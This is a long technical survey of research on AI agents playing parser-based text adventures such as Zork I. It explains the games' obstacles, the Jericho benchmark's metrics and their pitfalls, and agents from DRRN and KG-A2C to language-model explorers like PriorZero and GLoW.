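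Darkness limits how long a player can explore as well as where. Plotkin, who read Zork I's decompiled code for *Your load is too heavy* (2017), reports that the lamp goes out after 385 turns. The walkthrough takes 400 steps, though some are above ground or lit by a torch found further in. A player who maps the underground by lamplight may therefore run out of light before using what they have learned.

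The same code contains two limits on carrying. The total weight cannot exceed 100 units, of which a gold coffin alone takes 55, and this limit falls when the player is wounded. The second limit, on the number of objects, works by chance. Once the player holds more than seven objects, the chance of failing to pick up another is about 8 percent for each object held, or about 64 percent with eight objects. In Plotkin's test, the player's first attempt to take the sword failed, but the same command worked the second time. An agent that treats the first failure as permanent will leave the sword behind. Objects inside a sack count only towards the weight, so a player can avoid these failures by packing objects into the sack.

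Chance matters more in fights. According to TASVideos, a site about computer-assisted speedruns, the game uses the strengths of attacker and defender to select a table of possible results, then picks a result from it at random. The troll has a strength of 2 and the thief 5. The player starts at 2 and gains a point of strength for every 70 points of score, so it takes 210 points to match the thief. A player who attacks the thief early will probably die, and nothing in the game's text suggests that a higher score would help. The sword also weakens the troll, and a "nasty knife" weakens the thief.

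In a maze, different rooms look the same, and the player cannot tell from the text whether a move led somewhere new. A former player, writing in Electronic Book Review, recalls the "infamous maze" of Colossal Cave Adventure and a schoolmate who had obtained a map. Human players traditionally drop an object in each room as a marker, but in Zork I this works only until the thief picks the markers up. Ding and colleagues had a similar problem when they mapped the game *Night*, where the hallways on several floors are all called "Hall", and they had to invent separate names for them. An agent that recognised places by their printed names would merge these floors into one.

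Some games require the player to talk to characters or give them orders, with commands such as "john, turn off light". In Zork II, the player has to instruct a robot. Almost any action the player can take might also be given as an order, so each character adds a large set of possible commands.

Invented words cause a different problem because knowledge of English doesn't help with them. *Enchanter* and its two sequels have spells with names such as *rezrov* and *frotz*, which makes an object give off light, and players have to learn what each one does. *Enchanter* has so many valid actions because players can cast a spell on many different things. Ammanabrolu and Riedl point out that many of these spells recur with similar effects in other fantasy games, so experience with one game can help in another.

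Clues may also appear long before they are useful, as they often do in *Anchorhead*, a horror game in the style of H. P. Lovecraft. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the player should buy a cheese sandwich early on and feed it to a dog outside a pub. Hardcore Gaming 101's *Hitchhiker’s Guide to the Galaxy, The* explains that a hungry dog will swallow a microscopic invasion fleet, which spoils the game near its end. The player gets a second chance in a later scene, but only if they realise that the dog was the cause.

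### Positions from which nobody can win

The dog is a mild case of a larger problem, in which a player makes a mistake and doesn't notice that the game is now impossible to finish. In 1996 Plotkin proposed a scale for how a game treats players who get stuck this way, and the interactive-fiction community still uses it. The table gives the definitions and the number of games in each group in IFWiki's *Category:Works by cruelty scale*.

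| Rating | What can happen to the player | Games listed |
|---|---|---|
| Merciful | The player cannot get stuck | 594 |
| Polite | The player can get stuck or die, but notices at once | 410 |
| Tough | The player can get stuck, but can see in advance that an action is irrevocable | 106 |
| Nasty | The player can get stuck, and sees it only after the action | 64 |
| Cruel | The player can get stuck and not know it even afterwards | 128 |

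Only about a tenth of the listed games are cruel, but the older ones that researchers favour include well-known examples, such as *Zork I*, with its jewelled egg, and *Enchanter*, with a powerful scroll that works only once. *The Zarfian Cruelty Scale, Revisited*, Plotkin's later essay, explains that the scroll can solve any of several puzzles, only one of which has no other solution. A player who uses it on the wrong puzzle makes progress at the time but can never finish the game. Players generally discover this only by trying many combinations.

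Plotkin separates this kind of cruelty from puzzle difficulty, so a game full of easy puzzles can still be cruel.

Designers in the 1980s did not expect players to need only one attempt. Plotkin recalls in *Your load is too heavy* that players then assumed they would have to die and retry many times to solve a game. Opinion later turned against this. The first demand in Nelson's *A bill of players' rights* (1993) is that a game should not kill the player without warning. The full list, quoted in the forum thread *Old school adventures, new school IF, and player's bill of rights*, adds that a player should be able to win "without experience of past lives" and that the game should not become unwinnable without warning. Giving an agent a single attempt at *Enchanter* is therefore a harsher test than the game's original players faced.

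### Three tiers, judged in 2019

Hausknecht and colleagues sorted 56 games into three tiers. The medians below come from the figures they list for each game.

| Tier | Number of games | Median solution | Median steps per reward | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 18 | 67 steps | 8 | *Detective*, *Omniquest*, *9:05* |
| Difficult | 25 | 223 steps | 11 | *Zork I*, *Zork II*, *Zork III* |
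| Extreme | 13 | 412 steps | 15 | *Enchanter*, *Anchorhead*, *Trinity*, *Spirit* |

"Possible" games were those a learning agent had a credible chance of solving soon. They mostly have frequent rewards and need only simple commands. In "difficult" games, agents could collect some points but would need significant advances to finish. In Zork I, they explored the opening well but stalled underground, where they met darkness, mazes and fights. "Extreme" games are hard even for skilled human players, and the paper calls it inconceivable that the learning agents of the time could solve them. Twelve of the 13 extreme games limit what the player can carry.

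No single measurement determines a game's difficulty tier. *Infidel*, with a 226-step solution, is in the "possible" tier, while *Enchanter*, with a 265-step solution, is in the "extreme" tier because of its spells. *9:05* is in the easiest tier, presumably because its solution is short, although none of the four agents in the same paper scored any points on it.

These labels describe how well programs from 2019 could be expected to do. Most of those programs learned from game scores and started with little or no knowledge of the world. Language models start with far more, so the label "extreme" doesn't predict how well they will do, but the tiers are still useful as a rough ranking of the games' length and complexity.

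### Where the measurements mislead

A game with a short solution can be harder than one with a long solution. *Acorncourt* takes 17 steps and *Detective* 51, but Hausknecht and colleagues consider *Acorncourt* more difficult because a large share of its steps need complicated commands. Long games also involve a lot of walking. *Spirit* has 229 places on its route, and a player with a good map can cross familiar ground without solving anything. Length still makes a game more demanding, because the player has more to remember and more opportunities to make a fatal mistake.

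The number of possible commands exaggerates the problem for anyone with common sense, because people do not consider typing "eat troll with egg". In *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) measured how much of this sense a program can learn from human play. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on records of people playing other text adventures, then had it propose 30 commands at each point of 28 Jericho walkthroughs. On average, the proposals included about 40 percent of the valid actions. In Zork I, 30 proposals replace 115 million combinations of templates and words, so the number of combinations is a poor measure of the game's difficulty for a language model.

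Common sense can also mislead, and some designers relied on this. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Ford Prefect offers the player a towel. Anyone who knows the book would take it, since towels are so useful in the story, but Ford then wanders off and leaves the player to die.

A walkthrough's length is also a poor measure of the effort needed to find it, because the person who wrote it already knew which rooms were dead ends and which objects to ignore. Yao and colleagues give an average of 360 steps for their records of human play and 98 for the Jericho walkthroughs. The human average is between three and four times as long, but the comparison is unreliable because the human records cover hundreds of other games and the groups who played them did not necessarily finish. The figure of 98 is also hard to reconcile with the lengths that Hausknecht and colleagues list, which average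 222 for the same 28 games.

The spacing of rewards has the same weakness because it also comes from the walkthrough. Nine steps per reward in Zork I is the pace of a player who never takes a wrong turn. A newcomer may spend hundreds of steps between two rewards and learn something useful in many of them, such as where a locked door is or what the thief likes to steal, but neither the score nor the walkthrough records this.

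## Experiments that train an agent on one game

With practice, an agent can play a text adventure without some of the common sense a newcomer would need. In most early research on Jericho, a neural network started with no knowledge of a game, played it thousands of times and learned from the points it scored. Researchers then tested it on the same game. The resulting score measures how much of that game the network learned, but gives little idea of how well it would play an unfamiliar one.

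### Learning what a command is worth

The two networks in the first Jericho study, DRRN and Template-DQN, use a form of reinforcement learning called Q-learning. The network estimates a value *Q*(*o*, *a*) for taking action *a* after reading text *o*. This value is the number of points it can expect from then on, with later points counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1. After each command, the learning program compares the estimate with what happened:

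δ = *r* + γ max *Q*(*o*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*o*, *a*)

Here *r* is the points just earned, *o*′ is the new text, and the maximum is over the actions available next. A positive δ means that the action was better than the network had estimated. Training adjusts the network to bring δ closer to zero. The program also stores past steps and reuses them in training, so the network can learn more than once from a single lucky find.

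Hausknecht and colleagues published a Zork I session with the values a trained DRRN gave to its commands. The table shows the first twelve commands and their values.

| Command | Estimated value | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| open mailbox | 15.78 | 0 |
| take leaflet | 17.54 | 0 |
| south | 19.56 | 0 |
| east | 22.05 | 0 |
| open window | 25.55 | 0 |
| west (into the kitchen) | 28.65 | 10 |
| west | 21.32 | 0 |
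| push rug | 23.47 | 0 |
| open cover (the trap door) | 26.00 | 0 |
| take all | 28.88 | 0 |
| down (into the cellar) | 31.94 | 25 |
| turn on lantern | 7.35 | 0 |

The values rise by roughly a tenth per step on the way to the kitchen and again on the way to the cellar, as the formula predicts if γ is about 0.9. With that γ, going down to the cellar should be worth 25 + 0.9 × 7.35 = 31.6, close to the network's estimate of 31.94. The points for the cellar thus raise the values of the commands that lead up to it, including "take all", which picks up the lamp but earns no points. Just before that command, the network's estimate for going down was only 24.94, so it had learned to take the lamp first.

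The discount also makes distant rewards hard to learn from. With γ at 0.9, a reward 39 steps away, the average distance in Zork III, adds less than 2 percent of its points to the value of the current command.

The session ends in less familiar rooms. The network takes a painting in the gallery, which earns 4 points, and drops it on the next move, although putting it in the trophy case would earn more. Seven of the eight commands available then have values between 6.2 and 7.8, so the choice is close to chance.

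### Three ways to choose a command

The Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN) was designed in 2016 for choice-based games, but Jericho's list of valid actions lets it play parser-based games too. Four small text-reading networks turn the game's reply, the room description, the inventory and the previous command into lists of numbers, and a fifth does the same for one candidate command. The final layers combine these numbers into a single value. DRRN repeats the calculation for every command on Jericho's list.

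DRRN then picks an action at random, with higher-valued actions more likely. The probability of action *a* is *e*^*Q*(*a*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the listed actions. At the start of the Zork I session, "open mailbox" has a value of 15.78 and the three directions have values between 12.7 and 13.7, so DRRN opens the mailbox with a probability of about 82 percent. When the values are nearly equal, the actions are about equally likely. DRRN explores only through this random choice.

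Template-DQN (TDQN) builds its own commands by filling the blanks in templates with words. For Zork I, it estimates a value for each of the 237 templates and for each of the 697 words in each of the two blanks. This requires 1,631 estimates, whereas valuing every complete command separately would require 115 million. The agent then combines the template and words with the highest estimated values.

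Because TDQN scores templates and words separately, it can combine the best template, "take", with the best word, "north", into the useless command "take north". TDQN also takes its maximum over far more options than DRRN does, so a single overestimate is more likely to distort the learning. Hausknecht and colleagues added a second training signal that rewards the network for favouring templates and words that appear in the list of valid actions.

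In a log of TDQN playing *Gold*, a comic fairy-tale game, the agent types "undo wristwatc with overripe" and "sit on top of cow", neither of which helps. It also types "put on leaves" in a garden. The parser takes this as an instruction to pick up the leaves first, which pulls a root vegetable out of the ground and earns three points. The agent earns three more by dropping the vegetable in front of a cow. Its score of six reflects the parser's lenient reading of commands as much as any understanding of the game.

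NAIL plays each game without training on it, using rules its programmers wrote for mapping rooms and objects and for recognising when the game has rejected a command. A language model built from web text helps it decide what to try with each object. NAIL contains no information about particular games, but its developers used many of the test games while working on it.

### The first results

Hausknecht and colleagues trained DRRN on 16 copies of each game at once, for 1.6 million interactions in total, and TDQN on one copy for 1 million. They trained five separate agents of each kind per game and averaged the scores of the last hundred episodes (attempts at the game). They tuned the training settings on Zork I and used the same settings for every other game. They gave NAIL and an agent that chose at random from a few stock commands 1,000 steps each.

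On Zork I, DRRN averaged 32.6 of 350 points, less than it earned in the printed session by reaching the cellar. The table gives each agent's average normalised score over all the games and how much two of those games contribute, calculated from the raw scores.

| Agent | Published average | Share due to *Detective* | Share due to Colossal Cave Adventure | Average without these two games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
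| Random commands | 1.8% | 52% | 17% | 0.6% |
| NAIL | 4.9% | 24% | 6% | 3.6% |
| TDQN | 6.1% | 24% | 5% | 4.6% |
| DRRN | 10.7% | 16% | 3% | 8.9% |

(The raw scores give averages within 0.3 percentage points of the published ones. The conference version of the paper prints DRRN's average as 1.7 percent, evidently a misprint, since its own table of scores gives about 10 percent.)

More than half of the random agent's average comes from *Detective*, which mostly rewards walking from place to place. Another sixth comes from the 36 points that every player of *Colossal Cave Adventure* has at the start. Without these two games, the random agent's average falls by two thirds and DRRN's falls much less, so DRRN still outperforms random play.

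Another reason Colossal Cave Adventure is a poor test is that an agent that learns from points gets no short-term sign of progress. Hausknecht and colleagues note that the game's early rewards are mostly negative and that positive ones come only later.

DRRN's median score over the 33 games in the table of scores is 5 percent, half its mean, because a few games such as *Library* and *Detective* raise the mean. On five of the games, none of the four agents scored any points.

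Dividing each game's score by its maximum also distorts the average. Zork III has only 7 points, so one point there counts as much as 50 in Zork I. NAIL's 1.8 points in Zork III make up about a sixth of its average. Papers can also use different maximums for the same game. Hausknecht and colleagues divide scores on *Spellbreaker* by 600, while Gontier and colleagues list a maximum of 280, so 25 points are worth 4 percent in the first paper and 9 percent in the second.

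Some games award points for actions that have little to do with finishing them. *Deephome*, for example, gives a point for each new room. NAIL, which builds a map, scored 13.3 on it, while the two trained networks each scored 1.

Episode length also limited the trained agents. An episode ended after 100 valid actions, and 19 of the 33 games have walkthroughs longer than that, so even an agent that followed the walkthrough could not have finished those games. *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht, 2021) reports that a player who follows the walkthrough for Zork I has 45 points after about 30 steps and 157 after about 180, so the score at 100 steps would be somewhere between the two. DRRN's 32.6 points are 9 percent of the game's maximum but at least a fifth of what the walkthrough would earn in 100 steps.

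### Knowledge graphs and proposed commands

Later researchers tried to improve the agent's memory or the way it produces commands. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht (2020), in *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces*, did both with an agent named KG-A2C. After every command, the agent extracts facts from the text, such as which room the player is in and what they are carrying, and adds them to a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. An existing language-processing program does most of the extraction, and hand-written rules handle the layout of game text.

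KG-A2C condenses the graph into part of the network's input, so the agent has a record of objects and rooms it can no longer see. It also uses the graph to limit the words that can fill the blanks in a template. If the agent has met a lamp, a sword and a rug, the blank in "take _" can hold those words, but not "canary". Some puzzles require an object the agent has not yet met, so the program allows a few other words at random. KG-A2C chooses the template first and then each word based on its earlier choices, which helps it avoid commands like "take north".

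The agent used the same aids as TDQN, including the list of valid actions as a training signal. It matched or beat TDQN on 23 of 28 games, which suggests that the graph and the new way of building commands helped.

Q*BERT, the agent from *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue*, also builds a knowledge graph, but gets the facts by using BERT, a language model trained to answer questions about the text. *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* lists the better of the two papers' results for each game, which is 33.6 on Zork I. On the same game, it lists 38.3 for MPRC-DQN, which looks up relevant passages from earlier in the game and treats choosing a command as a reading-comprehension question.

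CALM, the version of GPT-2 from *Keep CALM and Explore*, lets an agent play without Jericho's list of valid actions. It proposes 30 commands at each step, and DRRN learns which to choose. This combination scored 30.4 on Zork I, close to the 32.6 that DRRN scored with the list. CALM's proposals therefore worked nearly as well as the list on that game, at least in the opening areas that the agents reached.

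These agents' scores on *Zork I* are too close for the ranking to mean much. When Yao and colleagues retrained DRRN in 2021, it scored 39.4 on the game, higher than any of the scores above. Its score also rose from 197.8 to 290 on *Detective* and from 1 to 57 on *Deephome*. They used the same method but different training details, and they fixed the random seed for each game. In a separate check with changing seeds, scores fell mainly on three games that involve chance, including *Zork I*. If a new agent beats an old published DRRN score by a few points, the difference may therefore come from the seed or the training settings.

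### Learning from recorded games

The agents described so far learn by playing. Gontier and colleagues instead used offline reinforcement learning, which trains a model on recordings of play. They made 1,005 recordings per game from Jericho's walkthroughs and trained a single model on all 33 games. The model was LongT5, a language model that can read long inputs.

Each training example contains the game so far, and the model learns to predict a goal, the next command and the game's reply, in that order. The goal is a number that measures how well the recorded game went. In one version it is the total of all points still to come, and in another it is the final score. The number is low for a game in which the player wandered off and died, and high for a nearly complete walkthrough. The model thereby learns to associate commands with how well a game went.

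When the model plays, it has to start from a high goal, or it will imitate the mediocre recordings that make up most of its training data. Gontier and colleagues use a method called exponential tilt. They choose the goal *g* that gives the largest value of

*P*(*g* | *o*) × *e*^(α*g*)

where *P*(*g* | *o*) is the model's probability for that goal after text *o*, and α sets the preference for high goals. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives a probability of 0.6 to finishing with 20 percent of the points and 0.05 to finishing with 60 percent. With α = 0 it aims for 20 percent. With α = 10, the first option comes to 0.6 × *e*² = 4.4 and the second to 0.05 × *e*⁶ = 20.2, so it aims for 60 percent.

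Learning to predict the game's reply as an extra task also raised scores across the 33 games, from 33 percent to 51 percent when averaged over all versions of the goal. On *Zork I*, the average score was between 50.8 and 68.3, depending on the version of the goal, and the best single run reached 142. On *Enchanter*, where DRRN had scored 20 of 400 in the first study, the models averaged 229.5.

These are large gains, but the models did not have to find the route themselves. Most of the recordings start with a stretch of the walkthrough, and one is the complete walkthrough, so the training data contain the solution to every game in the test. The model also read the list of valid actions at each step, and the test did not stop after 100 actions. The remaining difficulty came largely from chance. A command that worked in the recording may fail when the thief is somewhere else, and the model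 has to recover. Gontier and colleagues report that their models could not play games they had not trained on. The scores measure how well a model remembers a known route and recovers when a step fails, and they measure almost nothing about exploration.

### Playing without the words

Researchers often describe text adventures as tests of language understanding because the games consist entirely of text. Yao and colleagues tested whether a trained agent needs that understanding by removing the meaning from the text. They compared DRRN with three altered versions, and all four agents chose from Jericho's list of valid actions.

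The first version received only the name of the current room instead of the game's text, but it could still read the list of commands. Those commands contain a lot of information. For example, "unlock box" shows that there is a locked box nearby.

The second version received no words. A program turned each text into a hash and used it to generate a fixed list of random values. "Open window" always produced the same list, but "open windows" would have produced an unrelated one. The network could therefore recognise a text it had met before, but it could not learn from similarities between texts. The game still received the ordinary command. To a human, the same game would look like a series of meaningless codes, and Yao and colleagues point out that people would probably find it unplayable.

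The third version kept the words and was also trained to work out, from two successive texts, which command had come between them. This task, called inverse dynamics, pushes the network to record details that commands can change. The agent also earned a bonus for reaching situations where it did the task badly, to encourage exploration.

Yao and colleagues trained each version three times on each of 12 games, leaving out games on which DRRN could not score. The table gives the average score over the last 100 episodes for some of the games, and the normalised average for all 12.

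| Game | Maximum | Full text | Room name only | Codes | Full text with inverse dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zork I | 350 | 39.4 | 29 | 35.5 | 43.1 |
| Zork III | 7 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| *Detective* | 360 | 290 | 86.3 | 290 | 290 |
| *Deephome* | 300 | 57 | 8.5 | 58 | 57.6 |
| *Library* | 30 | 15.7 | 12.8 | 17 | 16.2 |
| *Pentari* | 70 | 26.5 | 21.7 | 51.9 | 37.2 |
| All 12 games | | 21% | 12% | 25% | 23% |

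The agent that saw only codes did as well as the one that read the text. It did worse on only one of the 12 games, *Zork I*, and its average was higher. Most of that lead comes from *Pentari*, and without that game the averages are almost equal, at 20.1 percent for the codes and 19.6 percent for the full text. It is safe to conclude that removing the meaning did no harm, but not that it helped.

This is possible because the agent plays one game, where the same text recurs and the same commands usually have the same results. An agent that can tell situations apart can memorise which command worked in each. This is harder for an agent that sees only the room's name, since the living room has the same name before and after the agent moves the rug. That version found nearly the same top scores during training as the others but could not return to them reliably. On *Detective* it once reached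 350 points but averaged 86.3.

Yao and colleagues ran each game again with a new random seed for every episode, because the fixed seeds had made memorising easier and might have explained the result. The averages for the full text, the codes and inverse dynamics all fell to about 17 percent, so the agent with codes still did about as well as the other two.

The researchers also tested whether what the agents learned on Zork I helped them in Zork III. They froze the part of the network that reads text and retrained the rest on Zork III for 10,000 steps. The version with inverse dynamics scored about 1 point, while the best score after 100,000 steps of training on Zork III alone was about 0.4. The version that read codes instead of text scored about 0.3, since the codes contain nothing to transfer. Ordinary DRRN did worse still, even though it had read the full English text, because what it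 learned from the words in Zork I was of little use in Zork III.

Inverse dynamics also helped the agent explore. The agent with inverse dynamics reached top scores of 54, 94 and 113 in its three runs on Zork I, while no run of any other version scored above 55. The final average scores differed much less, because reaching a high score once is easier than reaching it repeatedly.

Yao and colleagues blame the standard experimental design, because training and testing on the same game rewards memory, and a short list of valid actions makes memorising manageable. An agent's score under this design is therefore no evidence that it understands language. The study does not show that language is useless in these games, because a first-time player has no memorised values to rely on. Yao and colleagues recommend that agents write their own commands and play games they have not trained on.

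*Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (2022) is the most direct reply to the 2021 study, and Shunyu Yao, who was lead author of that study, is one of its joint first authors. Its agent reads the text and also receives a code for the situation as a whole, which covers the names of neighbouring rooms and the latest description of every room the agent has visited. The code can therefore show, for example, that the lamp is still in the living room when the agent is elsewhere. This agent scored 51.2 on Zork I, against 39.4 for DRRN, and did about as well over six games as agents with far more complex memory systems.

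The researchers then removed every part of the network that read text and left only the code. The score on Zork I fell to 4.13. Replacing their code with Jericho's exact one, which identifies every state of the game, raised the score only to 6.25, so knowing the exact state was not enough for the agent to play well.

The codes worked in 2021 because the game's reply, the room description and the inventory each had their own. Two situations with the same inventory shared part of their input, so the network could apply some of what it had learned in one to the other. In 2022 a single code stood for everything, so opening the window or dropping the leaflet produced a code with no resemblance to the old one, and the agent had to learn the new situation from scratch. On *Detective*, a small game with few situations, the score fell only slightly, from 288.8 to 281.3. On *Inhumane*, it fell from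 25.7 to 1.9.

The two studies agree more than their main claims suggest. An agent needs some way to treat similar situations alike, which it can get from reading text or, early in a game, from shared fragments of code. Neither study shows that the agents understood the text as a person does, and no agent in the 2022 comparison averaged half of the available points over the six games. Later puzzles, where a player has to act on a clue from much earlier, might require agents to get more from the text.

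### Joining a language model to a learned world model

A small network trained from scratch has to discover by trial and error that a closet is a dead end, while a language model can tell from the description. *PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of program. A language model suggests where to look, and a trained network estimates the value of its suggestions.

The trained network is a world model, which learns to predict what will follow an action, including the reward. Xiong and colleagues built theirs on an existing world model, UniZero. Before each command, the agent runs 25 simulations of action sequences with this model and favours actions that lead to good predicted outcomes. This is a form of Monte Carlo tree search that uses the network's predictions, whereas other agents search by saving and reloading the real game.

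The language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, is a small one with about 3 billion parameters. It reads the recent history and writes a short analysis without naming a choice, so that it does not settle on a command first and justify it afterwards. The program then calculates how probable the model finds each valid action and mixes this with the world model's own preference:

*P*(*a*) = (1 − α) *P*(world model) + α *P*(language model), with α = 0.5

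The mixing happens only at the first move of the search. Later moves exist only as the world model's internal numbers, so the language model has no text to read.

In *Detective*, for example, the agent has been walking back and forth between a hallway and a closet, although the game describes the closet as a place the player has no reason to be. The world model still gives a probability of 0.59 to north, which leads to the closet, and 0.24 to west. The language model gives west 0.95. The mixture is 0.595 for west and 0.305 for north, so the search now initially favors west, the way out.

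Both models continue to learn. The world model trains on the recorded play for 2,000 updates, and then the language model trains for 200. The language model's updates raise the probability of actions that turned out better than the world model predicted and lower the probability of the rest. A game that rarely awards points gives the language model little to learn from, so it also learns from the world model's estimates.

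Xiong and colleagues trained the agent separately on four games, with three runs per game and up to 50,000 game steps. That is about a thirtieth of the steps used to train DRRN in 2019, though each run took about 35 hours on four high-end graphics processors. The table lists the limits they set.

| Game | Maximum steps per episode | Actions allowed for at each step |
|---|---|---|
| *Acorncourt* | 50 | 45 |
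| *Detective* | 100 | 12 |
| *Omniquest* | 100 | 25 |
| Zork I | 500 | 55 |

The 500 steps on Zork I are enough for the whole walkthrough, while the 100 steps in the earlier studies were not. As in most of those studies, the agent chose only from Jericho's list of valid actions.

PriorZero did better than UniZero alone in all four games. It reached high scores much earlier in *Acorncourt* and *Omniquest*. In *Detective*, UniZero led at first but PriorZero later overtook it, and in *Zork I*, PriorZero ended with a higher score. Xiong and colleagues present these results as learning curves without a table of final scores, so they cannot be compared precisely with the scores of 39.4 and 51.2 from earlier agents.

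The agent and UniZero share the same world model, search and list of actions, so the difference in their results comes from the language model. A frozen language model helped early on, especially in *Zork I*, but scores then levelled off. Performance on *Zork I* collapsed when the researchers trained the language model from the start, before the world model had learned useful estimates, and also when they removed the search. A larger language model, with 7 billion parameters, learned faster on *Zork I* but gave less steady results on *Detective*. Xiong and colleagues ran each failed variant only once, which is enough to show a collapse but not to measure smaller differences.

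Xiong and colleagues also tested the small language model on its own in *Detective*, where it chose from the same valid actions without any training. Its score stayed low. They attribute this to short-sightedness, since a command can be a sensible reply to the latest text without leading to progress in the game.

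## Experiments with saved positions and repeated attempts

A trained agent spends much of its practice repeating the opening of the game. Before it can try something new in the cellar of Zork I, it has to get into the house, find the lamp and open the trap door, and one bad choice on the way can waste the attempt. With Jericho, an agent can save and load positions to skip this repetition. In a game where the same commands always have the same results, it can also get back to a position by replaying its earlier commands. Several research groups have built agents that return to earlier positions. Others have an agent start the same game many times with a record of what happened in earlier attempts.

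### Returning to a promising position

An agent that goes down to the cellar without the lamp and dies there still gains 15 points overall, so training on points alone teaches it to go down but not to prepare first. The first version of *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue*, from February 2020, attributes this failure to agents not going through the right sequence of commands often enough for training to reinforce it.

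*Go-Explore* (2019) introduced an algorithm for problems with rare or misleading rewards. In the original version, which *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) summarises, the agent repeats five steps:

1. It keeps an archive of the positions it has reached. Positions that match under a simplified description, such as the same room with the same objects in hand, share one entry, or cell. Each cell holds a score and the commands that led there.
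2. It picks a cell from the archive. The simplest rule is to pick at random, and another favours cells that the agent has rarely visited.
3. It goes back to that cell by repeating the stored commands.
4. It explores from there, at first simply by choosing random actions.
5. It adds every new cell to the archive. If it has reached a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, it replaces the old entry.

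The resulting route is reliable only if the game repeats exactly. Go-Explore therefore has a second phase that trains an agent to imitate the best route so that it can cope with changes.

A rough calculation for Zork I shows how much the archive can help. Getting from the field west of the house to a lit lamp in the cellar takes ten commands. With 13 valid actions at each step, the average for this game, a player choosing at random has about one chance in 138 billion of getting all ten right. An agent that starts from a saved position in the living room, already holding the lamp, needs only four more commands: move the rug, open the trap door, go down and turn on the lamp. Its chance is one in 28,561. If it also saves its position after each correct command, its chance of finding the next one is one in 13 on each try.

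In practice the archive also fills up with useless positions, such as the attic or the far side of the forest, and the agent doesn't know which positions lead to progress. The choice in the second step therefore matters a lot, and so does the description of a cell. If cells recorded only the room, the living room with and without the lamp would share an entry. Taking the lamp earns no points and takes a move, so the rule in the fifth step would keep the shorter route without the lamp.

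### Trained explorers and tree search

The second version of *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue*, from June 2020, added MC!Q\*BERT to the Q\*BERT agent. MC!Q\*BERT uses its knowledge graph to detect when it has reached a bottleneck. It learns a chain of policy modules, each trained separately to choose commands, so it can learn the next stretch of the game without unlearning the previous one. The researchers report that it beat the best earlier results on nine games and was the first learning agent to get past the grue in Zork I.

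XTX, short for eXploit-Then-eXplore, follows the Go-Explore pattern but uses trained networks for both returning and exploring. One network imitates the agent's best attempts so far to return to the limit of what it has explored. A second network, trained by Q-learning, then takes over and receives a bonus for reaching unexpected outcomes. XTX used about 800,000 steps per game and reached 103.4 points on Zork I. This figure and the others below for XTX and the tree-search agents come from *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*, in which Minsoo Kim and Seung-won Hwang compare these agents with their own, GLoW. All the agents in that comparison were given Jericho's list of valid actions.

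Tree search works differently. From the current position, the agent tries out many sequences of commands, records how each turned out, and spends more of its later tries on the promising ones. A common rule for choosing what to try next is PUCT, which became known through the Go program AlphaGo. In its usual form, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*a* | *s*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

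Here *Q* is the average result of action *a* so far, *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to the position, *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the agent has tried the action there, and *c* sets the weight given to exploration. *P* is the prior, an advance estimate of how good the action is. Suppose the agent has visited the living room 100 times without trying "take lamp", which has a prior of 0.4, or "open case", which has a prior of 0.05. With *c* = 1, the second term is 4 for the lamp and 0.5 for the case, so the search tries the lamp first, although taking it earns no points.

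MC-DML gets these priors from a language model. The model has a memory of earlier attempts, including deaths, so after the agent dies in the dark, the lamp can get a higher prior on the next attempt. MC-LAVE, an earlier method, uses the results of similar commands the agent tried elsewhere instead of a language model. If "take lantern" worked well in one place, MC-LAVE explores "take lamp" more in another. Each method used about 400,000 steps per game. On Zork I, MC-LAVE scored 45.2 and MC-DML 48.7, both less than half of XTX's score.

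Intelligent Go-Explore (IGE) replaces the random choices of the original algorithm with a language model, which picks the most promising position from the archive and plays on from there. Kim and Hwang adapted IGE to Jericho and limited it to 1,000 steps per game. They gave the same number of steps to ReAct, a plain language-model agent that writes down its reasoning before each command. ReAct made 20 separate attempts of 50 steps, with no memory carried between them.

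| Agent | How it explores | Steps per game | Score on Zork I |
|---|---|---|---|
| XTX | Imitates its best attempts, then explores with a curiosity bonus | 800,000 | 103.4 |
| GLoW | Language model analyses past attempts, picks a position and makes several attempts from it | 1,000 | 73.0 |
| MC-DML | Tree search with a language model's priors | about 400,000 | 48.7 |
| ReAct | Language model plays 20 separate attempts | 1,000 | 48.3 |
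| MC-LAVE | Tree search that draws on results of similar commands | about 400,000 | 45.2 |
| IGE | Language model picks a position and plays on | 1,000 | 44.3 |

ReAct, which had no archive or memory of its failures, did as well on Zork I as a tree search with 400 times its budget. Most of the agents probably stopped at the same place, since the egg, the kitchen, the cellar and the painting are together worth 44 points, and four of the six agents in the table scored between 44 and 49. Searching harder from the start of the game mostly finds those points again, but XTX and GLoW got further.

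Returning to earlier positions helped more in other games. IGE scored 71.3 on *Deephome*, compared with 11.0 for ReAct, and 316.7 on *Detective*, compared with 113.3. Both games give points mainly for entering new places. ReAct restarted from the beginning every 50 steps, whereas IGE could continue from where an earlier attempt had left off.

### GLoW and its two world models

GLoW (Global-Local World Models) keeps Go-Explore's archive and adds two kinds of analysis written by a language model. One helps the agent choose a position to return to, and the other helps it choose what to do there. Kim and Hwang call these analyses world models, but they are text, not trained predictors like the one in PriorZero.

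For the global model, the agent keeps every command and reply from its five best attempts. It ranks attempts by the highest score they reached at any point, so one that ended in death can still be among the best. A language model reads the five attempts and summarises which places they reached, what opened up new areas, where they got stuck, how they earned points and what to investigate next. From this it identifies key positions and judges each by two values: the score achieved in attempts that passed through it, and the score the agent might reach if it solved the current obstacle.

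The two values follow a standard formula for balancing known results against exploration, the upper confidence bound:

*V* + *c* √(log *N* / *n*)

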